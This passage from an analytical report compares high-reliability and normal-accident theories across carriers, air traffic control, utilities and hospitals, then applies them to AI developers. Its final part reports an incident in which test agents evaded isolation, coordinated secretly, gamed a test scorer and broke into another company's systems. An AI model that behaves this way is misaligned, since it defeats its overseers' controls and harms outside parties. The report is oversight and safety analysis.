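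Rijpma (1997), in *Complexity, Tight–Coupling and Reliability*, tried to resolve the deadlock between the two theories by connecting them. He examined how complexity and tight coupling affect organizations' strategies for becoming reliable, and how those strategies in turn affect complexity and coupling. An extra safeguard, for example, may catch errors but also make the system harder to understand, so both theories can be right about it. He found that the theories sometimes conflict and sometimes lead to the same conclusion about a particular event or safety problem, so each could draw on the other. By 2003 he was less hopeful, and titled his next article on the subject "From Deadlock to Dead End".

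Samir Shrivastava and colleagues proposed in 2009 that the two theories only appear to contradict each other, because they describe accidents at different points in time. An organization can keep a dangerous system safe for many years, as La Porte saw, and still have an accident eventually, as Perrow said. They admitted that this did not solve the deeper problem that neither theory was falsifiable.

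Perrow rejected the reconciliation. According to *Reconciliation can lead to better application*, Shrivastava and colleagues' reply to him, he thought they were wrong to consider time at all. He also thought that high reliability theory could not explain the class of accidents his theory was about, and that the misuse of power within bureaucracies might explain some other accidents. His position is consistent, but it means that no finite record can count against his theory.

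Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, describes the debate's core arguments as remarkably stable over the years and lists many complaints about vague concepts and unclear differences between the schools. One reason for the stability may be that researchers have mostly argued over whether accidents are inevitable, which no record can settle, rather than over the implications of both theories that a record could contradict.

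High reliability theory implies that if researchers score organizations on their practices in advance, those with high scores will later have fewer serious accidents than similar ones with low scores. The hospital studies test something close to this, and their mixed results give reason to doubt that the whole package of practices works. It would seriously weaken the theory if better studies kept finding no difference.

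Perrow's theory implies that system accidents should make up a larger share of accidents in complex and tightly coupled systems than in simple or loosely coupled ones. It also implies that careful management should reduce component failures much more than system accidents. An analyst could check both without knowing how many accidents to expect. To avoid the circularity that Perrow conceded in his chart, one group would have to classify the systems and another the accidents, without seeing each other's results. If the best-run nuclear plants had far fewer system accidents than the worst-run plants of the same design, the theory would fail an important test.

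Both tests need many more events than catastrophes alone provide. *Learning from Incidents* (Cooke, 2003) suggests that a system for reporting and learning from incidents could bridge the two theories, and such a system would also supply data. But people decide what to report, so if an organization's reports double in a year, the cause may be that its work has become twice as dangerous or that its employees are twice as willing to admit mistakes.

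## Did culture produce the reliability, or did the conditions around it?

Even if the three organizations were as reliable as the Berkeley group believed, the group still had to explain why. Karl Weick and his colleagues gave much of the credit to culture, meaning the assumptions and habits that people on the job share. But the organizations also had familiar technology, steady funding and outsiders who watched them closely. A company that wants similar results can teach its staff new habits, but it cannot easily create a strict regulator or a worried public.

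### Weick's case for culture

Weick set out the cultural explanation in a 1987 article, "Organizational Culture as a Source of High Reliability". According to AHRQ PSNet's *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability* (2019), a US health agency's summary, he argued that as technologies become more complex, the people who run them must too. He meant that a team needs enough different ways of understanding a situation to match the ways it can go wrong. Mixing people with different experience helps, and so do stories. A sailor who has heard how a missing safety pin helped set USS Forrestal on fire knows about a hazard too dangerous to discover by trial and error.

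Perrow argued that an organization can hardly be centralized and decentralized at once. Weick also had an answer to this, which was that people who share assumptions about what matters and what is dangerous tend to make compatible decisions even when they cannot consult one another. In effect, the organization centralizes during training and can then let people act alone. Suppose the telephone line between two control rooms fails during a storm. Controllers who have all learned to add space between aircraft when unsure will do so, and the result will be close to what a common supervisor would have ordered. A rulebook helps less here because its writers can cover only the situations they foresaw.

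Unlike individual skill, culture explains why a carrier keeps working in much the same way despite constant crew turnover. Whatever keeps the carrier reliable must pass from one set of people to the next.

Weick also thought that reliability was easy to neglect because its only visible result is that nothing happens, so staff may conclude that nothing needs doing. He therefore wanted managers to praise reliable work and not just wait for a lapse to cause trouble.

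### Five habits of attention

In a 1999 article, Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld described five habits that they thought produced reliable performance, and called the result collective mindfulness. Psych Safety's summary of the article, *Organizing for High Reliability*, includes several of their examples.

**Preoccupation with failure** means treating small errors as possible signs of a larger problem. When a sailor on a carrier reported losing a tool, which a jet engine could have sucked in, the carrier grounded all its aircraft, and the sailor received a commendation for the report. *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a set of slides from Finland's transport agency, Traficom, describes the attitude as assuming that every day will be a bad day, and adds that people find this hard to keep up.

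**Reluctance to simplify** means distrusting the first convenient explanation. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* gives the example of a circuit breaker that trips in a cockpit. A mindful pilot assumes that something is wrong with the aircraft, rather than deciding that the breaker is acting up again.

**Sensitivity to operations** means knowing what is happening now rather than assuming that work is going to plan. Flight Safety Australia describes a hospital administrator who called managers to a meeting scheduled for several hours, soon ended it, and told them to spend the rest of the afternoon talking to staff on the wards.

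**Commitment to resilience** means preparing to cope with surprises that nobody prevented. Weick and Sutcliffe, in *Managing the Unexpected*, recommend rotating people between jobs and teaching them extra skills, so that someone can improvise when the usual expert is missing.

**Deference to expertise** means letting whoever knows most about a problem decide what to do, whatever their rank. Junior airline pilots, for example, have a set phrase, "Captain, you must listen!", that they can use before warning of extreme danger. The 1999 article calls this habit "underspecification of structures".

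The paper argues that these habits do more than help people live with complexity and tight coupling. Mindful people, it argues, understand more of a complex system and can loosen its coupling by interrupting a process before it gets out of control. It is plausible that they understood more in all three Berkeley cases, but whether people can loosen the coupling depends on how much time they have. A sailor can interrupt a landing, but the Iberian blackout spread too fast for people to stop it, however attentive they were.

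### What the organizations could not create for themselves

The Berkeley researchers never claimed that culture had done everything. Their publications describe five conditions that made the work easier.

| Condition | What it looked like | Can an organization create it? |
|---|---|---|
| Well-understood technology | Equipment and procedures changed slowly, and staff knew them thoroughly | Only partly: it can adopt new equipment slowly, but it cannot make a new science mature |
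| Agreed goals | Leaders and staff accepted that both safety and performance mattered | Partly: leaders can build agreement, but this is harder if the goals conflict |
| Ample money | The organizations could pay for training, backups and people to check one another | Mostly not: Congress funds the Navy and the FAA, and regulators set a utility's prices |
| Outside overseers | Regulators, investigators and parent organizations could see failures and demand changes | Mostly not, though American nuclear companies set up their own inspecting body after Three Mile Island |
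| A public that will not tolerate failure | People noticed and criticized a lapse almost at once | No |

The Navy's funding was ample only in a relative sense. Rochlin and colleagues described the Navy as under constant budgetary pressure even in the 1980s, but it could still afford months of practice before each deployment.

Gene Rochlin included outsiders' demands in the definition of such organizations. The first of his 1993 criteria, which Roberts reproduces, is that the organization must stay reliable or lose permission to do its work. Bourrier, who also stresses these demands, thinks companies and regulators too readily attribute differences between organizations to "culture", when design choices, such as who reports to whom and how many people do a job, also matter.

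Conditions and culture may both explain the reliability, since conditions can act through culture. A demanding public may persuade a legislature to pay for training, and the training may produce careful habits. If so, those habits may fade in an organization that copies them without the conditions. Judging how much each contributes requires cases in which the conditions changed, or in which parts of one organization worked under different conditions.

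### How naval aviation became safer

Flight Safety Australia cites US Navy figures showing that 776 naval aircraft were destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015. That is a 111-fold drop, but the Navy also flew far more in the 1950s. If it flew four times as many hours in 1954 as in 2015, losses per hour fell by a factor of about 28, and even if it flew ten times as many, they fell by a factor of about 11.

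Accident rates show a similar pattern. The Navy had roughly fifty major accidents per 100,000 flight hours in the early 1950s, while its rate of Class A mishaps averaged 1.31 in fiscal 2016–25. The two categories are not identical, but differences in definition are unlikely to explain a fall of well over 90 per cent.

The Navy made four well-known changes in the years after 1952:

| Change | Introduced | How it helped |
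|---|---|---|
| Angled deck | From 1953 | An aircraft that misses every cable can fly off and try again, without running into a barrier or the aircraft parked ahead |
| Mirror landing aid | From 1955 | The pilot can see throughout the approach whether the aircraft is too high or too low |
| Training squadrons for each type of aircraft | Late 1950s | Pilots learn to fly a type before they join a squadron at sea |
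| Standard procedures (NATOPS) | From 1961 | Every squadron operates a given type in the same way |

The dates help to separate some of these effects. Carrier landing accidents fell from 35 per 10,000 landings in 1954 to 7 in 1957, before the Navy had introduced the training squadrons or the NATOPS manuals, so neither can have contributed. The new decks and landing aids probably account for most of the improvement, though pilots were also gaining experience with jets and the Navy had begun to analyze its accidents more systematically. The angled deck and the mirror spread through the fleet at about the same time, so it is impossible to tell from these figures how much each helped.

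The angled deck could affect only carrier landings, but naval aircraft also crashed during ordinary flights and at airfields ashore. When the NATOPS manuals appeared, the overall accident rate was still many times what it is now. It kept falling for decades, while the Navy standardized training and procedures, improved maintenance, and bought aircraft with more reliable engines. Nobody has shown convincingly how much each cause contributed, so it would be a mistake to credit the whole decline to whichever change happened to precede a particular drop.

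The benefits of the new equipment also depended on crews learning to use it. Rochlin and colleagues point out that the angled deck and the jets forced crews to relearn how to launch, land, park and refuel aircraft. No book explained how to fit the new equipment into existing routines, and crews could practice only at sea. A crew that hid its mistakes would have learned more slowly. Culture may therefore have affected how quickly the Navy benefited from better decks, but no measurements of culture from the 1950s exist to test this.

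Most of the fall in the accident rate happened before the Berkeley group came aboard in the 1980s. The researchers saw skilled crews whose equipment, manuals and training had already removed much of the danger. They could not observe how the same crews would have done on a straight deck.

### Two weeks less preparation

One carrier the Berkeley researchers followed provides a small test of what happens when a condition changes. To save money, the Navy shortened the ship's pre-deployment training by two weeks.

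The crew had to finish its training during a difficult mid-ocean exercise, which put an enormous strain on everyone, according to Rochlin and colleagues. The ship passed, but only after the referees adjusted how they judged it. The researchers thought the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher, and the crew was openly unhappy with its own performance, which continued to affect morale.

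The ship belonged to the same navy as the others and had the same kinds of chief petty officers, manuals and traditions, but a modest loss of practice still made its performance worse. This suggests that a reliable culture needs constant and expensive upkeep. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one ship, no accident followed, and the researchers gave no count of errors. The crew's unhappiness slightly supports the cultural explanation, because a careless crew might have been pleased to pass.

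### The controllers dismissed in 1981

Air traffic control changed much more in August 1981, when about 13,000 controllers went on strike. Federal employees had no right to strike, and two days later President Ronald Reagan dismissed the more than 11,000 who had not returned to work. The FAA lost about two-thirds of its controllers. It kept the system running with supervisors, controllers who had stayed at work and military controllers on loan.

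The FAA also cut traffic, at first reducing flights at the busiest airports by as much as half during peak hours and spacing out the rest. It allowed traffic to grow back over the next few years as new controllers finished training. The National Transportation Safety Board reviewed the system a few months after the strike and concluded that it was operating safely, but warned about fatigue and stress among the people who remained.

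If safety had depended mainly on the shared habits of an experienced workforce, losing so many people should have been very dangerous. The FAA compensated by giving the remaining controllers fewer aircraft to handle. The extra time and space loosened the coupling, in Perrow's terms. But the supervisors had been controllers, so some of the old culture remained, and a few years without a collision between airliners does not rule out a moderate increase in risk.

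The dismissals also complicate the Berkeley group's view that air traffic control depended on long experience and stable teams. Most of the controllers at work in 1987 must have joined within the previous six years. Either the controllers who kept their jobs had passed on the culture very quickly, as Weick's theory allows, or long experience mattered less than the researchers thought.

### Two destroyers in 2017

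On 17 June 2017 the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a container ship off Japan, and seven sailors drowned. On 21 August USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. Both ships belonged to the same navy as the carriers and shared their ranks, discipline and long tradition of teaching skills at sea.

Their crews had worked under worse conditions. The Government Accountability Office found that 37 per cent of the training certifications for cruisers and destroyers based in Japan had expired by June 2017, compared with 7 per cent two years earlier. These ships were so busy that their schedules included no dedicated training periods, which carriers get before a deployment. In 2003, the Navy had also replaced a months-long course for new ship-handling officers with computer discs and learning on the job.

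Sailors on the McCain transferred control by mistake while trying to share the work of steering between two consoles. They thought the steering had failed, and the ship turned across the tanker's path. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the Navy's poor oversight, which had left the crew with too little training and inadequate bridge procedures.

These collisions make it hard to attribute carriers' reliability to naval culture in general. The cultural explanation could still hold if flight decks have their own culture, which a destroyer's bridge does not share. But a flight deck's culture grows during weeks of practice that the Navy protects for carriers and had allowed to disappear for destroyers in Japan.

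### The other parts of Pacific Gas and Electric

Pacific Gas and Electric offers a comparison within a single company. The Berkeley group had not studied its gas pipelines or how it maintained its power lines.

On 9 September 2010, one of the company's large gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. A section of pipe from 1956 had a badly made lengthwise weld, but the company's records described the pipe as seamless. Staff took 95 minutes to stop the flow of gas. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the explosion on the company's weak program for finding dangerous pipe, and criticized the state regulator for failing to notice the weakness.

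On 8 November 2018, a worn metal hook broke on a nearly century-old transmission tower, and a live power line swung loose. It started the Camp Fire, which destroyed most of the town of Paradise and killed 85 people. Prosecutors found that nobody had climbed the tower to inspect it since at least 2001. In 2020, the line's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter.

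Roberts lists San Bruno among recent cases of organizations failing to operate reliably. Good work in a control room cannot make a company safe if its pipes are defective, and Roberts acknowledges that the group may have solved the wrong problem precisely by studying only parts of organizations.

Diablo Canyon had no serious accident during the same years under the same corporate owner, so company-wide culture cannot explain the difference. Outside oversight may explain part of it. Federal inspectors work full time at every American nuclear plant, while the state had few people to inspect thousands of miles of buried pipe. People also fear a reactor near their homes, but few San Bruno residents knew that a large gas pipeline ran under their streets.

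Even if the nuclear plant had a better culture than the gas department, that would leave unexplained how one company produced both. The different demands of outsiders are a likely reason. The jobs also differed in how much there was to notice. Reactor operators get new readings every second, while a hook can wear away for ninety years without changing any control-room reading. To notice the wear, the company would have had to pay someone to inspect the hook.

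Outside pressure has limits too. In 2015 the state penalized Pacific Gas and Electric $1.6 billion for the San Bruno pipeline explosion, and the following year a federal jury convicted it of six felonies. Both punishments concerned gas pipelines, and neither prevented the Camp Fire, which started on the company's electric grid.

### When safety has to compete

Dulac and colleagues object that most of the organizations in the Berkeley research found it unusually easy to put safety first. Air traffic control exists largely to keep aircraft apart, so safety is most of its job. A carrier in peacetime launches and lands aircraft mostly for training, and its captain can cancel flights in bad weather without serious consequences. NASA could have made the shuttle perfectly safe by never launching it, but that would have defeated the shuttle's purpose. So it helps little to tell organizations that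 explore space or sell chemicals to agree that safety comes first.

Dulac and colleagues use NASA to show how an organization can put another goal ahead of safety while its managers still praise safety. Before the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, NASA gave shuttle employees screensavers that counted down to a deadline for the International Space Station. Employees could be completely reliable at meeting such a deadline and still make the next flight more dangerous.

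On a carrier, the conflict appears in wartime, when speed and the wider campaign may take priority over the safety of aircraft or even the ship. Dulac and colleagues could find no statistics comparing carrier accidents in peace and war, and instead mention the grounding of USS Enterprise and the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the cruiser USS Vincennes in 1988. The Vincennes was not a carrier, but it was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, so it is a fair example of combat stress. The Enterprise is a poor example because it hit an underwater rock during an exercise off California in November 1985. If anything, that accident shows that the crew of one of the two carriers in the Berkeley study could make a serious mistake in peacetime. USS Harry S. Truman's losses in the Red Sea support the objection better.

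The Berkeley group had partly answered this before anyone raised it. Another of Rochlin's 1993 criteria is that the organization must maintain both safety and a high level of performance and service, and counts as a failure if either slips. Rochlin and colleagues wrote in 1987 that the tension between safety and efficiency was greater on carriers than in the other operations they studied. Later researchers in the same tradition treat this conflict as normal. Roberts describes work by Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai, who found that highly reliable organizations continually negotiate which goal has priority and reward people for both safety and efficiency.

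The reply is right that these organizations felt pressure. Dulac and colleagues go too far when they say that a peacetime carrier has no conflict between safety and other goals, because the loss of two weeks of preparation plainly sacrificed safety to save money. Controllers at Reagan National also had to fit in more aircraft than they could comfortably separate. But this doesn't show that either organization could resist the pressure. The carrier went ahead with its exercise, and the airport kept its arrival rate until the collision. The Berkeley group's evidence is much stronger for days when crews could meet both safety and other goals than for days when they had to choose.

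### Hospitals that adopted the principles

Hospitals have tried to copy the culture without most of the conditions. *High reliability organising in healthcare*, by Myers and Sutcliffe, reports that programs based on high reliability theory have become common, and that the body that accredits American hospitals has proposed that every healthcare institution adopt the theory's principles. It also says that little is known about how well these programs have worked.

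Some of the most encouraging results come from hospitals that compared their records before and after a program. Cincinnati Children's Hospital reported in 2012 that serious safety events had fallen from 0.9 to 0.3 per 10,000 adjusted patient-days. That is a large improvement, but the study had no comparison hospital and the program combined several changes, so the study cannot show what the cultural part contributed.

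Before-and-after studies can also make luck look like success. Suppose a hospital that averages ten serious events a year has sixteen one year, and its alarmed managers start a program. The next year it can expect about ten again, a fall of more than a third, even if the program does nothing.

Comparing hospitals with one another, as Randall and colleagues did, avoids this problem but creates another, which also arises with the carriers. A hospital with plenty of nurses and money might score well on safety culture and harm fewer patients without the first causing the second.

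Error counts can also be misleading. Psych Safety notes that the 1999 article on mindfulness relied on a 1996 comparison of nursing units by the organizational researcher Amy Edmondson. The better-led units reported more errors because their staff were more willing to admit them.

Rotteau and colleagues, in a study discussed by Myers and Sutcliffe, examined whether staff took up the principles at all. They observed and interviewed staff at a Canadian hospital with a program called Caring Safely. Participants described more progress in noticing failures, questioning simple explanations and paying attention to operations than in letting expertise override rank. The program had taken hold best among nurses. Some people rejected parts of it, including one who said, "We definitely don't have a reluctance to simplify". The study includes no figures for harm to patients, and one hospital may not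 be typical.

Myers and Sutcliffe are sympathetic to high reliability theory, which Sutcliffe helped to create, so their criticism of these programs carries some weight. They think many hospitals teach the vocabulary in a classroom but change little about the work. Training often reaches only one of the departments or professions that treat the same patients. If doctors think the principles are for nurses, a nurse trained to speak up may have to work with a surgeon who hasn't been trained to listen.

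Hospitals also lack some of the outside support that the Berkeley organizations had. Myers and Sutcliffe point out that an airline would never leave the investigation of a crash entirely to its own flight crews, yet hospitals often let their own clinicians investigate medical errors. Some hazards are beyond any single hospital's control, such as medicines with similar names or incompatible equipment from different manufacturers. Staff can check such medicines more carefully, but manufacturers and regulators must act to change the names.

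## Do AI developers work under the same conditions?

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do three very different kinds of work. They train new models, use models inside the company, and serve finished models to the public.

To train a model, a developer runs a program on thousands of chips for weeks or months. The program adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it gets good at predicting text and then at doing useful tasks. Nobody writes the resulting behavior line by line, so staff have to test the model to find out what it does. They then use models inside the company to write code, run experiments and help build the next model. They give much of this work to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as code or web access. They also test agents before release. The company then releases the model to customers, and it answers huge numbers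 of requests until a newer one replaces it.

The Berkeley group mostly studied the repetitive operation of finished systems. Of the three activities, only serving the public fits that description. The table compares all three with the Berkeley cases on the conditions that made reliability easier there, plus a few that matter for AI.

| Condition | Berkeley cases | Training new models | Use inside the company | Serving the public |
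|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-understood technology | Yes, for most single tasks | No | No | Partly: staff understand the service better than the model |
| Repetition with quick feedback | Yes | No: few runs, and flaws may appear months later | Many tasks, but staff may miss a harmful action for weeks | Yes for obvious errors, no for hidden ones |
| Stable system | Mostly | No: each run should produce something new | No | For a few months at a time |
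| Agreed goals | Mostly | Safety competes with speed | Safety competes with speed | People disagree about which errors are acceptable |
| Money, and willingness to slow down | Usually enough of both | Ample money, limited willingness | Ample money, limited willingness | Ample money, limited willingness |
| Outside oversight | Strong | Weak and mostly voluntary | Weakest, because outsiders see little | Stronger, because customers see many failures |
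| Errors that people can contain | Often on carriers, least on the grid | Usually, by halting the run | Only if the agents' isolation works | Partly, by withdrawing the model |

The three kinds of work overlap. Developers now let agents practice with real tools during training, so a model can affect other computers before anyone considers it finished, as happened at OpenAI in 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

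In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI technology. Nobody had told them to. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking tests of their hacking ability with some safeguards reduced. They got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems. A model that OpenAI used only internally was the main cause.

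OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. Their report is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* (Shivam), a news article on both reports, gives the main figures. About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them joined the activity against Hugging Face.

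The trouble had started in May, when agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another through an internal service that OpenAI provided for installing software. By the end of that month, agents had also found a way onto the internet. OpenAI took the compromised service offline in early July and rebuilt it, but on 8 July the agents found another way to exchange messages through it. More than 50 agents found this new message board within hours.

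At first the agents were only trying to cheat on the test. Many had concluded that their problems were impossible, so they looked for ways to make the automatic scorer accept a false solution. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), within four hours the agents had a cheat that would work on the whole test, and they then spent days trying to get it past the scorer. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort.

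The incident is a good example of interactive complexity. Staff had put each agent in its own isolated environment, but all the environments used the same service, which connected them in a way nobody had planned. The incident was also a common-cause failure, because that one service defeated the isolation of some 1,200 agents at once. The test was partly a safety measure, since a developer needs to know how well its models can hack before releasing them. As with the zirconium in the Fermi reactor, a safety measure helped to cause the accident.

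The evidence for tight coupling is weaker. The Iberian grid lost synchronism with the rest of Europe within seconds, while the agents' project ran for days. OpenAI could have stopped the test at any time without losing much, so in Perrow's terms the process could be delayed. But staff could stop it only if they knew what was happening. If the agents posted 70,000 items over the six days from 8 to 13 July, they posted one about every seven seconds. Reading them all at one a minute would have taken a person about 29 working weeks. Much like the Ohio grid operators whose alarms had failed in 2003, OpenAI's staff had time to act but no accurate picture of the system.

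Perrow might not have counted this as a system accident. OpenAI knew in early July that something had compromised the service. It rebuilt the service and put it back into use, and within days the agents could exploit it again. That looks more like the missed warnings before the Challenger disaster, which he attributed to avoidable mistakes. But rebuilding a compromised service is a sensible response to an ordinary security fault. It fails only if the cause is a large group of agents looking for ways to communicate, which few people would have expected.

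The agents also worked together like a good carrier crew. They shared what they had learned, asked one another for help and divided large problems into smaller tasks. One agent posted about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and agents that received assignments often delegated parts of them. This cooperation made the group more effective at something its developer did not want. Their behavior is an extreme case of the difference between reliability and safety that Leveson and colleagues describe.

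### How well do developers understand their models?

La Porte and Consolini wrote that people in the organizations they studied knew almost everything technical about their work. AI developers say something close to the opposite. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI systems. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* also reports his concerns that methods for seeing inside a model remain limited and that powerful models may evade the tests meant to assess them.

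Amodei has commercial reasons to emphasize how powerful his products are, and he acknowledges that critics accuse the company of hype. METR's investigation is better evidence because it shows what happened when skilled people tried to understand a real event. The investigators judged that reading the records by hand would be "completely infeasible" in the time they had, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacks. They did not notice any lies in its analysis, but were not confident they would have detected one.

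A check like this can easily fail when the model it is checking does, because a second copy of the model will probably accept the same kinds of bad argument as the first. On a carrier, this would be like asking the person who misidentified an aircraft to check the identification. Hjalmar Wijk of METR found that the agents' reasoning often swayed the AI analysis, which he called "very credulous" (The Indian Express, *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*).

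Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that AI is not too strange to assess by familiar methods. They apply the same engineering tradition as Leveson and count people, incentives and management as parts of a system. In their view, a model that scores well on safety tests is like a component that meets its specification, and the system it belongs to can still be unsafe.

The Hugging Face incident supports this part of their argument, because testing one agent alone would have revealed little about what over a thousand agents would do if they could communicate. But Kroll and colleagues also reject the idea of risk "from AI", partly because it draws attention away from risks in real systems. Their rejection is harder to accept after July 2026. The shared service and the weak monitoring mattered, but so did a model's tendency to pursue a high score by unauthorized means,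 since ordinary office software in the same environment would not have attacked another company.

### Slow feedback and constant change

If an operator sets the arresting gear wrongly, the crew may find out within seconds. AI developers also learn of obvious errors quickly. When a new version of a model gets simple arithmetic wrong, customers complain the same day, and staff can compare it with the previous version.

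Less obvious errors can last for years. Kroll and colleagues describe a model that American health providers used to decide which patients needed extra care. It used the cost of each patient's past treatment to judge how ill they were. Providers had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated how much care Black patients needed. The model worked as designed, and patients who missed out could not know that a different model would have made a different decision. Its developers would not have learned much about the problem even from millions of uses.

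Training gives even less feedback. A developer might choose some training data in March and discover a resulting flaw in October, after making thousands of other choices that could also have caused it. Developers also have few large training runs to learn from. If a company has trained ten major models without a disaster, and the risk was the same each time, the 95 per cent upper bound on that risk is about 26 per cent per model. The first ten models are also poor evidence about the eleventh, because each model is usually more capable than the last.

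Training models is also more like designing a new type of aircraft than running a flight deck, and the Berkeley group studied people who operate aircraft, not the engineers who design them. Even aircraft engineers can use well-tested physics to predict how a new wing will behave before anyone flies it, while AI developers have no equally reliable theory for new models. It is also less clear whose expertise should count in AI research. An experienced deck hand usually knows both how to move an aircraft and how it could hurt someone, but a researcher who is excellent at making models more capable may know little about how they could become dangerous.

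AI developers now get better feedback in one respect. Amodei argues that slowing AI development in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to a significant degree, so researchers could not study those problems properly. Current models can do both, and he thinks researchers could learn a great deal from them if they had more time.

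AI developers may not have that time, because models change much faster than carriers did. Amodei says AI progress has sped up drastically since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps build the next generation of AI. This also couples one generation to the next. If a model with a hidden flaw helps prepare its successor's training, the flaw may affect the successor before anyone finds it.

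Anthropic has tried to loosen this coupling. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, the company now waits 14 days after training a new model before using it for research on the next model's capabilities. Perrow would call this delay slack, and it is the kind of structural change he recommended. Two weeks is short, though, since OpenAI's agents misused a shared service for about two months before the company understood what they were doing. Amodei has also proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a model could develop its own successor without human involvement.

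### Which failures are acceptable?

In Roe and Schulman's terms, a wrong answer about a recipe is like a brief power outage, but an AI agent breaking into a hospital's computers is like a release of radiation, which must never happen.

Most other AI failures are much harder to place. L.A. Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an interviewer that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. The Navy, the FAA and every electric utility also accept some bad things, but the Navy knows fairly precisely which ones and how often they happen. Altman's remark could cover anything from a rude chatbot to an attack on a power station. The people at risk also differ. A flight-deck accident mostly harms sailors, who know that their work is dangerous, while Hugging Face had no part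 in OpenAI's decision to run its test.

Unlike the organizations in the Berkeley cases, AI companies have a large say in what counts as failure in their own work. In air traffic control, for example, Congress and the public had largely settled this before any controller came to work. The newspaper's columnist thinks AI executives want only the regulation they have designed themselves, though that may be too cynical about some of them.

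### Rivals and the promise to pause

Money is less of a problem for the largest AI developers than it was for the Berkeley organizations, but they find it hard to slow down. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it needs before developing more capable models, and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

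This change is revealing because Anthropic has presented itself as the most cautious of the large developers. A carrier captain can cancel a day's peacetime flying without losing the ship to a rival captain, but a developer that stops alone may lose customers and staff. It may also think that less careful companies will build the technology instead. The Live Science opinion article *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* calls the companies hostages of one another. If one company releases a dangerous model, the others may feel they have to follow.

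Nine months later, Anthropic did slow down, postponing the start of training for its next major model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects and had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He could extend it if the company had not made enough progress by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

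Anthropic postponed the start of training, although some headlines described this as a delay to the model's release. The difference matters because a company that has spent months and a great deal of money training a model has much stronger reasons to release it. Six weeks is a substantial delay in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and it would halve a three-month lead.

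*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's share price rose on the news. This is some evidence that investors do not always punish a developer for slowing down. But it is one reaction to one short delay, and they might respond differently to a year-long pause.

Amodei believes that competition can even make companies safer, and calls this a "race to the top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He instructs new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, argues in response that Anthropic is then running both the race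 to the top and the race to stay ahead, and encouraging others to do the same, which is a bad trade-off if even the best company's practices are inadequate.

Amodei still describes pausing AI development altogether as "infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. When the FAA cut flights after the 1981 strike, no rival air traffic system could have taken the traffic. An AI developer that cut its work as sharply would need its rivals to agree to do the same, or a government to make them.

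### Who checks the developers?

The NTSB investigated the Washington collision independently of the FAA, but after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI, the company under investigation, decided how much outsiders could examine. Wijk and colleagues investigated at OpenAI for a total of six days. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI limited the inquiry to the week of the attack, which left out most of the two months in which the agents had misbehaved. OpenAI's own report covered both months, but in less depth than METR had covered the week.

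OpenAI deserves some credit for inviting outsiders in, since no law appears to have required it. Wijk and colleagues also state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what their report notes. The larger gap is that they set out to study how the agents behaved, not how OpenAI's managers made decisions. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's report contained little reflection on the company's decision-making or safety culture. As a result, the public knows more about how 1,200 agents divided their work than about who at OpenAI approved the test, who knew about the problems in May, and whether anyone objected.

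METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such events. The Decoder lists the access investigators would need, including the ability to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. Most of this access would be normal in an air crash investigation.

Outsiders may not hear about an incident. Representative Suhas Subramanyam told The Indian Express that he believed the Hugging Face attack was unprecedented, but could not be sure because companies report such events voluntarily. Amodei writes that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Without compulsory reporting, nobody can say how many there have been. A company that reports its incidents honestly may also look more dangerous than one that hides them.

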